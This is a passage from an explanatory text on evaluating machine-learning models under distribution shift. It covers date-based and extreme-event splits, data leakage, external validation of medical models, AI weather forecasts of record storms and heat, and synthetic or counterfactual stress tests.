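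When outcomes take time to appear, a split by date needs a gap between the last training example and the cut-off. If a lender wants to predict defaults within two years, a model trained at the end of 2020 can use only loans made by the end of 2018, because nobody yet knew how the newer ones would turn out. A split by date also tests a model only on conditions that occurred after the cut-off. The test on 2001 mortgages described earlier, for example, would have included no national fall in house prices.

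For extremes, developers choose a threshold, remove every training case beyond it and test on the cases they removed. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out that a random split can't replace this test, because both sides may contain equally extreme storms. Removing the extremes also makes the training set smaller, which could lower performance on its own, so developers need to compare the model with one trained on an equally small set that still includes extremes.

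### How information leaks into the test

A held-out score is too high if information about the test cases reaches the training process. The simplest such leak occurs when the same patient appears in both the training and test sets. Suppose a patient has five chest X-rays and a developer randomly assigns 80% of all images to training. If one of the five lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 99.8%. A model can then recognise the patient's ribs or pacemaker instead of the disease. Developers should split by patient, and when they split by hospital, they should also check for patients who visited more than one.

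Another leak comes from preparing the data before splitting it. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) simulate 50 patients in two equal groups, with 5,000 measurements that are pure noise, so no model can do better than a 50% error rate. But if an analyst picks the 100 measurements that best match the groups across all 50 patients before running cross-validation, the estimated error is about 3%. This happens because the test patients' groups were used to pick the measurements. Filling in missing values and rescaling inputs usually do less damage, but developers should fit those steps to the training cases alone too. Averages that include the test hospital give the model information it wouldn't have about a new hospital.

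Developers can catch both kinds of leak by shuffling the answers between patients and rerunning the whole procedure, including the preparation. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If it stays higher, the model is recognising patients or the preparation has used the answers. Shuffling won't reveal inputs that staff recorded only after the outcome, such as a prescription for the disease the model is meant to predict. To find those, someone has to check when each input was recorded.

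### WILDS and its successors

Researchers often built their own artificial shifts before *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) provided ten datasets with fixed splits based on real differences such as hospitals, camera locations, countries and years. One dataset, Camelyon17, has about 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies tuning data, and a fifth supplies the test data. A standard network averaged 93.2% accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the fifth hospital, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across random seeds. The images come from only 50 slides, ten per hospital, and the test covers transfer to only one new hospital.

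Later benchmarks extended the idea. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) has five datasets split by date, and performance on them fell by an average of 20% from familiar to later periods. *TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) covers 15 tasks with tabular data, such as hospital records and loan applications. Special training methods have had mixed results. When the WILDS team added unlabelled data from the new settings, methods designed to use it helped little. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) randomly varied only the features they expected to be misleading, such as tissue stain colour, and beat the best earlier results on three datasets by 3.2 to 15.2 points. But researchers have compared many methods on the same fifth hospital since 2021, which risks adaptive overfitting.

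### External validation in medicine

Unlike leaving out one site, which tests a training method, external validation tests a finished model at a site not involved in its development. The best-known case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had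 sepsis.

The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had since changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use. The orders mattered because doctors who prescribe antibiotics often already suspect an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested the original version on 77,582 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after doctors had begun to act on their own suspicions, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, which showed that much of the model's apparent skill came from inputs that reflected what the doctors already thought.

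More recent studies have found even larger drops, but small or badly matched external data can exaggerate them. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five standard models to detect chronic kidney disease, using the records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. All five had an AUROC of 1.00 on the 61 held-out patients, but between 0.48 and 0.58 on 97 patients from a Boston hospital.

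Eniolade warns that the Boston figures aren't estimates of how the models would perform in a real clinic. The records came from a free demonstration set of 100 patients, published for workshops and software development. Only 23 of the 97 Boston patients (24%) had kidney disease, compared with 62.5% of the Indian patients. Seven of the models' 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from India, which carried no information about individual patients.

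The Indian and Boston inputs may also have been mismatched. One of the models, a logistic regression, gave all 97 Boston patients the same diagnosis. It was right for 23.7% of them, exactly the share who had kidney disease. Together with its very high predicted risks, this suggests that it diagnosed every patient with the disease. The task should have been easy, because Eniolade defined the disease in Boston mainly by blood creatinine, which was one of the inputs. Albumin may be part of the explanation. The Indian data grade albumin in urine from 0 to 5, and healthy people usually score 0. Hospital laboratories more often measure albumin in blood, where a value of about 4 is normal. Eniolade lists albumin among the Boston laboratory values without specifying the kind. If it was blood albumin, healthy patients would have had values that indicate severe illness in the Indian data. Testers should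 check units and definitions before they attribute a failure at a new site to the model.

A study in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies* tested a model that identifies high-risk pregnancies on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, reports that its AUROC fell from 0.964 on Asian benchmark data to 0.865. When the alert threshold was set so that 80% of lower-risk women triggered no alert, the share of high-risk women the model identified fell from 95.7% to 74.5%. The overall score also hid a much worse result among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, where the AUROC was 0.581. That group had only about 127 women, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.430 to 0.732, so the model may have done no better than chance or may have kept some ability to identify those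 at high risk.

The researchers removed 1,987 duplicate records before the comparison, more than the 1,524 records they then used from outside the Nigerian clinics. If they had left the duplicates in, a random split would have put many copies in both the training and test sets and raised the benchmark score. The choice of training data affected performance about as much as the move to Nigeria did. In Nigeria, models trained on one public collection had an AUROC of 0.920, while those trained on another had 0.816. Logistic regression, the simplest method, kept its performance better than the more complex ensembles. All the Nigerian results come from only three hospitals.

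### Removing the strongest storms

Few medical studies can separate the effect of a missing condition from everything else that differs between two hospitals. Weather researchers have more control, because they can delete a type of storm from the training data and leave the rest alone. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and then repeats the step from its own prediction. (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.)

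The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at the centre, so the researchers removed every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three of five grades. They also removed the two snapshots before each removed snapshot, because FourCastNet trains partly by predicting two steps ahead and would otherwise still have learned to predict strong storms. A control set was the same size but kept all the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

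The control models did about as well as models trained on all the data. Both predicted the storms' strengthening fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. The models trained without strong storms could barely forecast anything stronger than they had trained on, and having less data was not the cause. When a forecast began with a storm already past the 988 hPa limit, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 mph in a day, none of their forecasts went below 980 hPa in five days, while nearly all the forecasts from the other models fell below 970 hPa, the Category 5 threshold.

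None of this showed up in ordinary scores, because all three versions were about equally accurate for global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones. Forecasters relying on the version trained without strong storms would have known where Lee was going but expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

In another experiment, the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, from the training data. These models predicted that every Category 5 test storm in that basin would strengthen, and many of the forecast pressures fell below 970 hPa. They forecast 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms about as well as models trained on all the data. The models had therefore learned something useful about strong storms in one ocean from those in another. Strong storms outside the tropics hadn't helped, although many had equally low pressure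 and had stayed in the training data throughout. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts rather than from condensing water vapour, and their winds and pressures are related differently.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* describes a similar transfer in a real forecast of the 2024 Dubai rainfall, which was unprecedented for the region but not for the world. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share FourCastNet's limit because those models learn in much the same way. But they tested only one fairly early model, because each of their 25 copies took about a week to train on four processors.

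### Record-breaking heat

Testing on local records takes less computation because it doesn't require retraining the model. For *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. On all the data from 2020, most of the AI models they tested beat HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. On the record-breaking cases, HRES beat all of them at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken.

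Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, object that this compares two different kinds of forecast. The AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts one possible outcome. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to reach 38°C or 42°C and the record is 41°C. A perfect forecast of the average would be 40°C, which is below the record, even though the record is broken half the time.

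This explains the shortage of predicted records better than it explains the larger errors. If the true temperature is *a* degrees above the average of the possible outcomes, forecasting that average gives a squared error of *a*². Forecasting one of those outcomes at random gives a larger expected squared error, *a*² plus the variance of the outcomes. HRES must therefore have had either better information about the record days or a tendency to run hot on them. In Wessel and colleagues' data, HRES was warmer than the average of the Centre's multi-run physics forecast in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a random draw would be warmer in about half.

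Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing sets of forecasts (ensembles) from AI and physics models, using heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. The AI ensembles also gave more accurate probabilities. The ranking depended partly on which reconstruction of the weather the researchers treated as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases and another reconstruction contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When judged against ERA5, the physics ensemble gave better probabilities of a record in some comparisons, including at three days ahead. The AI models again did better when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin.

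These counts contain far fewer independent events, because one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring grid points. Many of the records are also extreme only locally. A record temperature for London in July might be ordinary in Madrid, so the training data may include plenty of similar heat from elsewhere. Predicting such a record is closer to Sun and colleagues' test with one missing ocean basin than to their test with no strong storms anywhere. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a limit on what AI models can extrapolate.

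### Hurricane forecasts in use

AI models have a strong record on real hurricanes. In Alet and colleagues' tests on 2023 and 2024, the average position of the DeepMind model's forecasts was off by 230 km five days ahead, compared with 370 km for the European Centre's physics ensemble. Earlier AI models underestimated the strongest winds, partly because their training data divide the world into squares about 28 km wide, which blurs the core of a storm. After Alet and colleagues added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training, the DeepMind model also predicted wind speed more accurately than a specialised American physics model.

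Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, show that the weakness persists in models without that extra training. They tested three AI models on 178 cyclones from years after each model's training period. The best model, also from DeepMind, forecast location more accurately than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, but it still tended to underestimate peak winds over the first several days.

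Live forecasting is the strictest split by date, because next week's weather can't have leaked into the model. The US National Weather Service tested AI tools with its partners before using any for operational decisions in 2025. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by September 2026, DeepMind's model was the most accurate of the season and was beating the National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts in the Atlantic and the Pacific. The model forecast a week in advance that Hurricane Isaias could form, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Dan Brown, the National Hurricane Center's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can still "wildly flip" their forecasts from one run to the next, so specialists have to decide which ones to trust.

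These successes are compatible with Sun and colleagues' result. The operational models trained on decades of data that included Category 5 storms, so a new one is rare for them but not unprecedented. Their record is excellent evidence of how they will perform in new seasons, but much weaker evidence of how they will handle a storm stronger than any in the data, which could become more likely as the climate warms.

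### When the held-out condition isn't new

Developers can remove a named group from the training data and still leave many very similar cases in it. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, using more than 700 tests on databases of crystals. Each test removed one group, such as every material containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry. The models then predicted the removed materials' formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

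Most of the tests were easy. The researchers scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the group's average. When they left out one element at a time from one large database, a neural network scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and a much simpler model based on decision trees did so for 68%. The main failures were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

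To find out why, Li and colleagues mapped the materials according to the models' internal representations, placing materials with similar representations close together. They then checked how many training materials surrounded each test material. For magnesium, 76% of the removed materials lay in well-covered regions. The models represent an element by properties such as its place in the periodic table, so magnesium resembles its neighbours even when it is missing from the training data. For oxygen, 87% of the removed materials lay outside the covered regions, and the R² for those was close to 0. The same check undercut an earlier claim that large models had gained a new ability to handle compounds of five or more elements after training only on simpler ones, because the training data already covered 92% of those compounds.

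The distinction also affects whether more data will help. Errors fell steadily on well-covered tests as the training set grew, but on the hard ones more data helped little or did harm. Increasing the number of hydrogen-free training materials from 10,000 to a million made the error on materials with hydrogen about five times as large.

A good score on an easy split is still useful to somebody who wants predictions for magnesium compounds, but it is misleading when developers present it as evidence that the model works on unfamiliar materials in general. Developers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a hard test as an easy one. Sun and colleagues' model couldn't forecast Category 5 storms, even though storms outside the tropics had reached the same pressures, which made the Category 5 storms seem familiar when judged by pressure alone.

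Developers can check for both mistakes by measuring how close each held-out case is to the training data and scoring the near and far cases separately. Measuring closeness needs no labels, but it is only a rough guide, since Li and colleagues found some large errors in well-covered regions and some small ones far outside them. Developers can also run a very simple model on the same split. If it does almost as well as on a random split, the held-out condition probably isn't very new. For the pneumonia company, a hospital that shares its scanners and radiologists with another of the ten would be an easy test. Leaving out both hospitals at once would be a harder and more informative test, but the company would then have fewer than ten separate observations.

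## Building tests for conditions with no data

The pneumonia company can't hold out rural hospitals or maker B's portable scanner, because its data include neither. Collecting real cases would be best, but until the company has them, it can only make up test cases or alter existing ones. Each case also needs a correct answer to compare with the model's output, and that answer can be harder to get than the case itself.

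### Three types of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues divide stress tests into stratified, shifted and contrastive tests. A stratified test splits the test data by some feature and scores each part separately. They split the data for the skin-condition model mentioned earlier by skin type, using a standard scale. The accuracy of the model's ten copies varied more within some skin types than overall. A developer could therefore have judged one copy fairer than another, although the same training procedure had produced both.

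Stratified tests can reveal failures that an average hides, but only if somebody has recorded the feature and the group is large enough. Of about 4,080 photographs in the skin test, only 109 showed type V skin, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 13 points. A stratified test can't cover a condition with no cases. It also misses any shortcut that works in every group. In the earlier example of red ones and green sevens, the model that used only colour would score 100% on both digits.

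A shifted test measures a model's average score on a distribution P′ that differs from the original test distribution P. Testers can apply a transformation T, such as blurring, to every input x and score the model on the pairs (T(x), y), where y is the original label, or they can collect new data in a different way. D'Amour and colleagues did the latter when they tested their model for diabetic eye disease on images from an unfamiliar type of camera. The probabilities from two copies of the model were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but differed markedly in reliability on the new one.

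Shifted tests can reveal a general loss of accuracy, but not which part of the change caused it. Average accuracy can also hide large differences between models. On the ObjectNet photographs, the retrained copies of ResNet-50 had almost identical accuracy, yet pairs of them gave different answers on an average of 51% of the pictures.

A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on matched inputs that differ in one respect. D'Amour and colleagues tested language models that rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. They used short sentences about somebody walking, in which the walker was a woman, a man or a member of some profession, such as a doctor. If s(a, b) is the model's similarity rating for the sentences about a and b, the score for doctors is

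δ = s(woman, doctor) − s(man, doctor)

If a model doesn't associate the profession with either gender, δ should be about zero. As in the pronoun task described earlier, the team compared the scores of 100 retrained models with the actual share of women in each profession. Here the correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

This kind of test can expose a shortcut even if nobody knows the right similarity score, because the tester only needs to know that the two scores should match. But it covers only the differences the tester thought of, and two matching answers can both be wrong. A pneumonia model that gave every patient a 3% risk would pass every contrastive test in which the answer should stay the same.

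### Corruptions and hand-written cases

The easiest way to make new cases is to corrupt existing ones with noise, blur or altered contrast. The original label still applies as long as the corrupted image contains enough information to determine it. A slightly blurred photo of a cat still shows a cat, but heavy blur can erase a small patch of pneumonia, making a model's failure to detect it unavoidable. A widely used set of corruptions for photographs has 15 types, each at five strengths. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used the middle strength because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong.

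People can also write test cases by hand and supply the correct answers themselves. In the sentence "The plumber thanked the customer because she had paid early," the customer is the one who paid, whether the pronoun is "she" or "he." A model that changes its answer when the pronoun changes is relying on gender. Such pairs are easy to write for text and simple records, but people can't draw convincing X-rays by hand.

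Rostamzadeh and colleagues compare hand-written test cases to unit tests, which programmers use to check a small piece of code for known ways it could fail. They argue that developers should test corner cases directly instead of relying on averages, because a model with 99% accuracy can have severe faults in the other 1%. Missing one more pedestrian in a test of 10,000 cases lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points, but the same failure could stop the release if the case is on a list that the model must pass.

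Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose that developers write down the required behaviours from the start, rank failures by severity and publish the test results with the model. Developers should also test the model together with the other components it will work with, since errors can compound. As an early example of this approach, the researchers cite a 1986 article that proposed testing language systems on both a random sample and sets of sentences that express one meaning in different ways.

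The comparison with software has limits. A programmer can often read the code to see which inputs it will treat alike, but a neural network that recognises one pedestrian at night may miss the next, so developers need many variants of each corner case. The share of hand-written cases that a model passes also isn't an estimate of its accuracy in use, because the writers decided how often each kind of case appears. Corner cases can show that a dangerous failure exists, but developers need a representative sample to learn how common failures are.

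### Edited images

Image generators can change more specific features of an image than blur or contrast. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used one to test for a known shortcut in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. In the dataset it used, only 1% of images showed a drain without a collapsed lung, and the test set had 16 of them.

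The researchers took images that showed both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and had the generator remove the collapse while leaving the drain unchanged. This gave them about 630 test images, each labeled "no collapsed lung" because they had told the generator to produce that. A classifier that was right 93.3% of the time on the ordinary test was right on only 17.9% of the edited images.

The edits could have caused that drop, so the researchers also tested a second classifier. They had trained it on other data to detect the disease and to outline drains and collapsed lungs. It scored 93.7% on the ordinary test and 81.7% on the edited images. Badly flawed edits should have caused a similar drop in this model's score, so most of the first model's drop probably came from its reliance on drains. The second model's 12-point drop could come from imperfect edits or from some reliance on drains.

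Researchers tested a COVID-19 classifier whose positive and negative training images came from different sources. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 5.5% when they removed the signs of disease but left the marks that identified the source. A model trained on positive and negative images from the same source scored 74.4% on the ordinary test and 76.0% on the edited images. A developer who used only the ordinary test would have chosen the worse model, because it scored about 25 points higher on that test.

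Edited images can also provide the matched pairs for a contrastive test. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs. From one classifier to the next, the training data linked the disease more closely to the direction of the X-ray beam, which often depends on whether the patient can stand. Editing images to change only the beam direction changed 11% of the predictions of the classifier trained without this bias, and 47% for the most biased one. The classifiers' AUROCs on real images were all between 0.72 and 0.84, which gave little sign of the problem. The 11% is the baseline, since some predictions change even when the training data contain no such shortcut.

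### Simulation and automatic search

A driving simulator creates the road, the traffic, the sensor readings and the movement of the car. It records where every simulated pedestrian is, so it can supply exact labels for the camera images. Testers usually check the car's behaviour against a rule, such as "no collision", instead of comparing it with a right answer. Simulation also lets the car's actions affect what happens next. If the car brakes late, it will be closer to the pedestrian in the next image, whereas a recording would continue unchanged.

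Testers can also use synthetic images to vary one condition at a time. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, point out that if only the fog changes, any loss of accuracy must come from the fog. They add that developers have used synthetic images much less for testing than for training, and that conclusions from such tests depend on the quality of the simulation.

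There are too many possible scenarios to run them all. If one in 100,000 leads to a crash, 10,000 random runs have about a 10% chance of including one. A search program is more likely to find a crash because it uses the result of each run to choose the next. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road at time t and walks at speed v. The program records the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian, m(t, v), then changes t and v to shrink the gap until it reaches zero, which means a crash. For images, a search program can calculate which small changes to the pixels would increase the model's error most. The changes must be too small to alter the right answer, because the test reuses the answer for the starting image, as tests with corruptions do.

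A search can find a failure without showing how likely it is. Testers also need a rule for excluding crashes that no driver could avoid. A search on one version of a model may be of little use for the next. D'Amour and colleagues showed this in a simplified mathematical model of a neural network, where a small change chosen to harm one trained copy tripled its error but barely affected another copy with the same ordinary error. Developers who retrain a model should therefore repeat the search as well as rerun the old failures.

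### Synthetic records for small groups and new populations

Much of the early work on synthetic tests used images, but many medical and financial models use tables of records. For tabular data, *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) proposes training a generator on the real test set and using it to produce a larger test set or one with a shifted distribution. The generator produces the outcome along with the other columns, so the outcomes used to score the model are themselves predictions.

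Data generated from a test set can be more informative about a small group than the test set itself, because the generator can use patterns from the whole dataset to fill in the group. This reduces the effect of chance. In one dataset, some combinations of race and age had only two real cases. Across such combined groups, the average error in estimated performance was 11.9 points with synthetic data and 20.3 with the real test set alone. However, if a small group differs from the others in a way that its few real cases don't show, the synthetic data won't reflect that difference.

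To imitate a shift, the user changes the distribution of some columns, such as age, and the generator fills in the rest. If c stands for the changed columns, the synthetic records follow

p(other columns | c) × p_new(c)

Van Breugel and colleagues tested a generator of synthetic test records on cancer data. They trained the generator and seven types of prediction model on American patients, then estimated the models' accuracy on British ones. The generator received only a few columns of the British data, such as age. Its estimates were off by 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 25.8 for estimates from the American test set. Three other methods, which used complete British records except for the outcomes, were off by 20 to 25 points.

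This was a good result on one pair of countries, but the method assumes that the relation between the changed columns and everything else stays the same. A generator trained on the loans of careful lenders would have reproduced their low default rates even after lenders stopped checking borrowers. Van Breugel and colleagues also train several generators and use the spread of their estimates to measure uncertainty. The spread can reveal an unstable estimate, but not a gap in the data that all the generators share.

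### Imitating another scanner

The most direct evidence for medical images comes from *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2026). A counterfactual image shows how the same patient's scan might have looked if one thing had been different, such as the scanner. To make one, a neural network compresses the original image into numbers meant to describe the patient's anatomy. The researchers then change the label for the scanner or the patient's recorded sex, and the network rebuilds the image from the same numbers and the new label.

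The researchers tested models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and models that grade breast density in mammograms. They trained each model on one group, such as images from one scanner, and altered its test images to imitate another group. Then they compared the predicted change in performance with the actual change on real images from that other group. They matched the real images to the original test set by diagnosis and age for the X-rays, and by breast density for the mammograms, so that differences in patient mix would not distort the comparison. For each experiment they trained three types of network with three random seeds each.

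The counterfactual tests correctly predicted whether performance would improve or worsen in all 18 comparisons between X-ray scanners, 15 of 18 between sexes, all 36 where both scanner and sex changed, and 26 of 27 for mammograms. The correct predictions included an improvement on one X-ray scanner.

The researchers ran the same comparison with five standard corruptions, which altered gamma (the brightness of midtones), contrast, brightness, sharpness or blur. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual change, in percentage points of average precision for X-rays and of AUROC for mammograms. (Average precision is high when a model ranks patients with the disease near the top.)

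| Target group | Counterfactual images | Five corruptions, best to worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-rays, female patients | 1.1 | 1.7 to 3.7 |
| X-rays, male patients | 1.3 | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| X-rays, Philips scanner | 1.7 | 4.1 to 4.5 |
| X-rays, IDC scanner | 3.2 | 3.1 to 8.6 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 3.1 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.3 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

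Counterfactual images also had the smallest error in all four tests where both the scanner and the sex changed. At least one corruption did slightly better than the counterfactual images on the IDC scanner, and all five did on the Lorad Selenia. But the best corruption varied from test to test, so a developer without real data wouldn't know which to choose. Across the eight X-ray shifts, the counterfactual error averaged 1.6 points, while the best single corruption, gamma, averaged 3.6.

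The study gives weaker evidence that the method can identify which model will cope best. Stammel and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the X-ray scanners, τ was 0.49. If all nine models declined on one scanner and improved on the other, as the averages suggest, the 81 of 153 pairs that compare different scanners would give a τ of 0.53 by themselves. In that case, the method ranked models on the same scanner no better than chance. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, which is too high to come only from comparisons between the two groups.

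The method also needs images from the target group so that the generator can learn what they look like. Stammel and colleagues trained their generator on images from every scanner and both sexes, but without diagnoses and without the patients used for testing. A hospital could therefore use the method when it has images from a new scanner but no diagnoses for them. When the recorded sex is changed, the generator may also alter other things that differ between male and female patients in the data, such as how staff took the image.

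### When made-up cases mislead

The main objection to all these methods is that a made-up case may be unrealistic or leave out whatever would have caused a failure. Even photorealistic images can differ from real ones in ways that people don't notice. For *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), researchers had four leading generators recreate 10,400 photographs of bears and big cats. A neural network could easily tell the copies from the originals. According to *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), generators also tend to trade variety for realism in each image, so they cover only a limited part of the range of real images.

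An image editor can make the same mistake that the test is meant to catch. When Pérez-García and colleagues used LANCE, an earlier editing method, to edit out a collapsed lung, it sometimes removed the drain too, because the two usually appear together in the training data. A classifier that relied on drains would then correctly answer "no collapsed lung", and the test would miss the fault. Another LANCE edit made a robust model look worse than it was. The edit moved the edges of the lungs while adding fluid to them, so the original outlines were no longer the right answer. The overlap between the model's outlines and the originals fell from 95.5% to 78.9%, but only to 93.9% when RadEdit made the same change.

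Newer generators haven't removed the problem. When Xing and colleagues checked images whose view their generator had changed, a separate classifier found the original fluid status in only 73% of them. The classifier may have been wrong about some of the others, but some edits may also have changed the diagnosis.

Supporters of synthetic tests reply that a test doesn't have to look real if it predicts real failures, and that developers can check this on the few real shifts they have. The bear and cat experiment offers some support, since models that made more errors on synthetic images also tended to make more on real ones. For simple corruptions, the evidence has been mixed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that resistance to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of resistance to natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions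 to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes a way to choose sets of corruptions that better predict resistance to natural changes.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, using both artificially corrupted images and real photographs of snow, fog, rain and night. The models' average performance on the corruptions correlated at 0.76 with their performance in the real conditions. For individual conditions, the correlation was 0.87 between artificial and real snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between altered brightness and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. Appearance was a poor guide to how well a corruption would predict performance, since the artificial snow didn't look much like real snow to people.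 Because these figures compare raw scores, part of the agreement may come from some models being better in all conditions. The correlations also can't show whether a corruption lowers performance by as much as the real condition does.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies and distinguished two kinds of simulator error: false confidence when the simulator is easier than reality, and false alarms when it has flaws of its own. They recommend running the same scenarios in simulation and with a physical car, then counting how often the pass/fail results differ in each direction. If a car passes 30 scenarios in simulation and also passes all 30 on a test track, up to about 10% of its simulated passes could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence because they may share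 a flaw.

More realistic images don't necessarily make a simulated driving test more accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can determine whether it stops before hitting someone. Testers can find out which differences between simulation and reality matter by replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared full simulation, two mixtures of real and virtual parts, and fully physical tests, using a small vehicle with a camera and a laser scanner.

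The pneumonia company could check its generator in a similar way. It has 800 pneumonia cases from maker A's portable scanner, so it could train a pneumonia model without maker A's images, alter other X-rays to imitate that scanner, and compare the predicted change in performance with the change on maker A's real images. If the prediction is badly wrong for maker A, the company has little reason to trust one for maker B. Even if the prediction is right, the company has evidence from only one earlier change of scanner, and it still needs some images from maker B's scanner to train the generator.

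## Reading the results

Suppose the pneumonia company gets some rural X-rays, and its model is right on 90% of the city X-rays but only 82% of the rural ones. The company has to work out whether 82% is good enough, how much chance could have affected that figure, and whether a different model would have done better. Some research suggests that it could have answered the last question without any rural X-rays, because the model that does best in familiar conditions usually does best in new ones too.

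### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy under a distribution shift against its held-out accuracy. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and tested on new photographs collected in much the same way, the line had an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. For satellite images taken years after the training images, R² was 0.984. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

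The axes don't show plain percentages. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them, so equal steps in accuracy aren't equally hard to achieve. Miller and colleagues therefore plotted Φ⁻¹(accuracy), using the same function as the mortgage formula. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the new condition) = a × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b

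A line can preserve the models' ranking even when performance drops sharply for all of them. The table uses a = 0.7, a value from one of the paper's simulations, and b = 0.

| Held-out accuracy | Accuracy in the new condition | Increase in errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 81.5% | 1.9 times |
| 95% | 87.5% | 2.5 times |
| 99% | 94.8% | 5.2 times |

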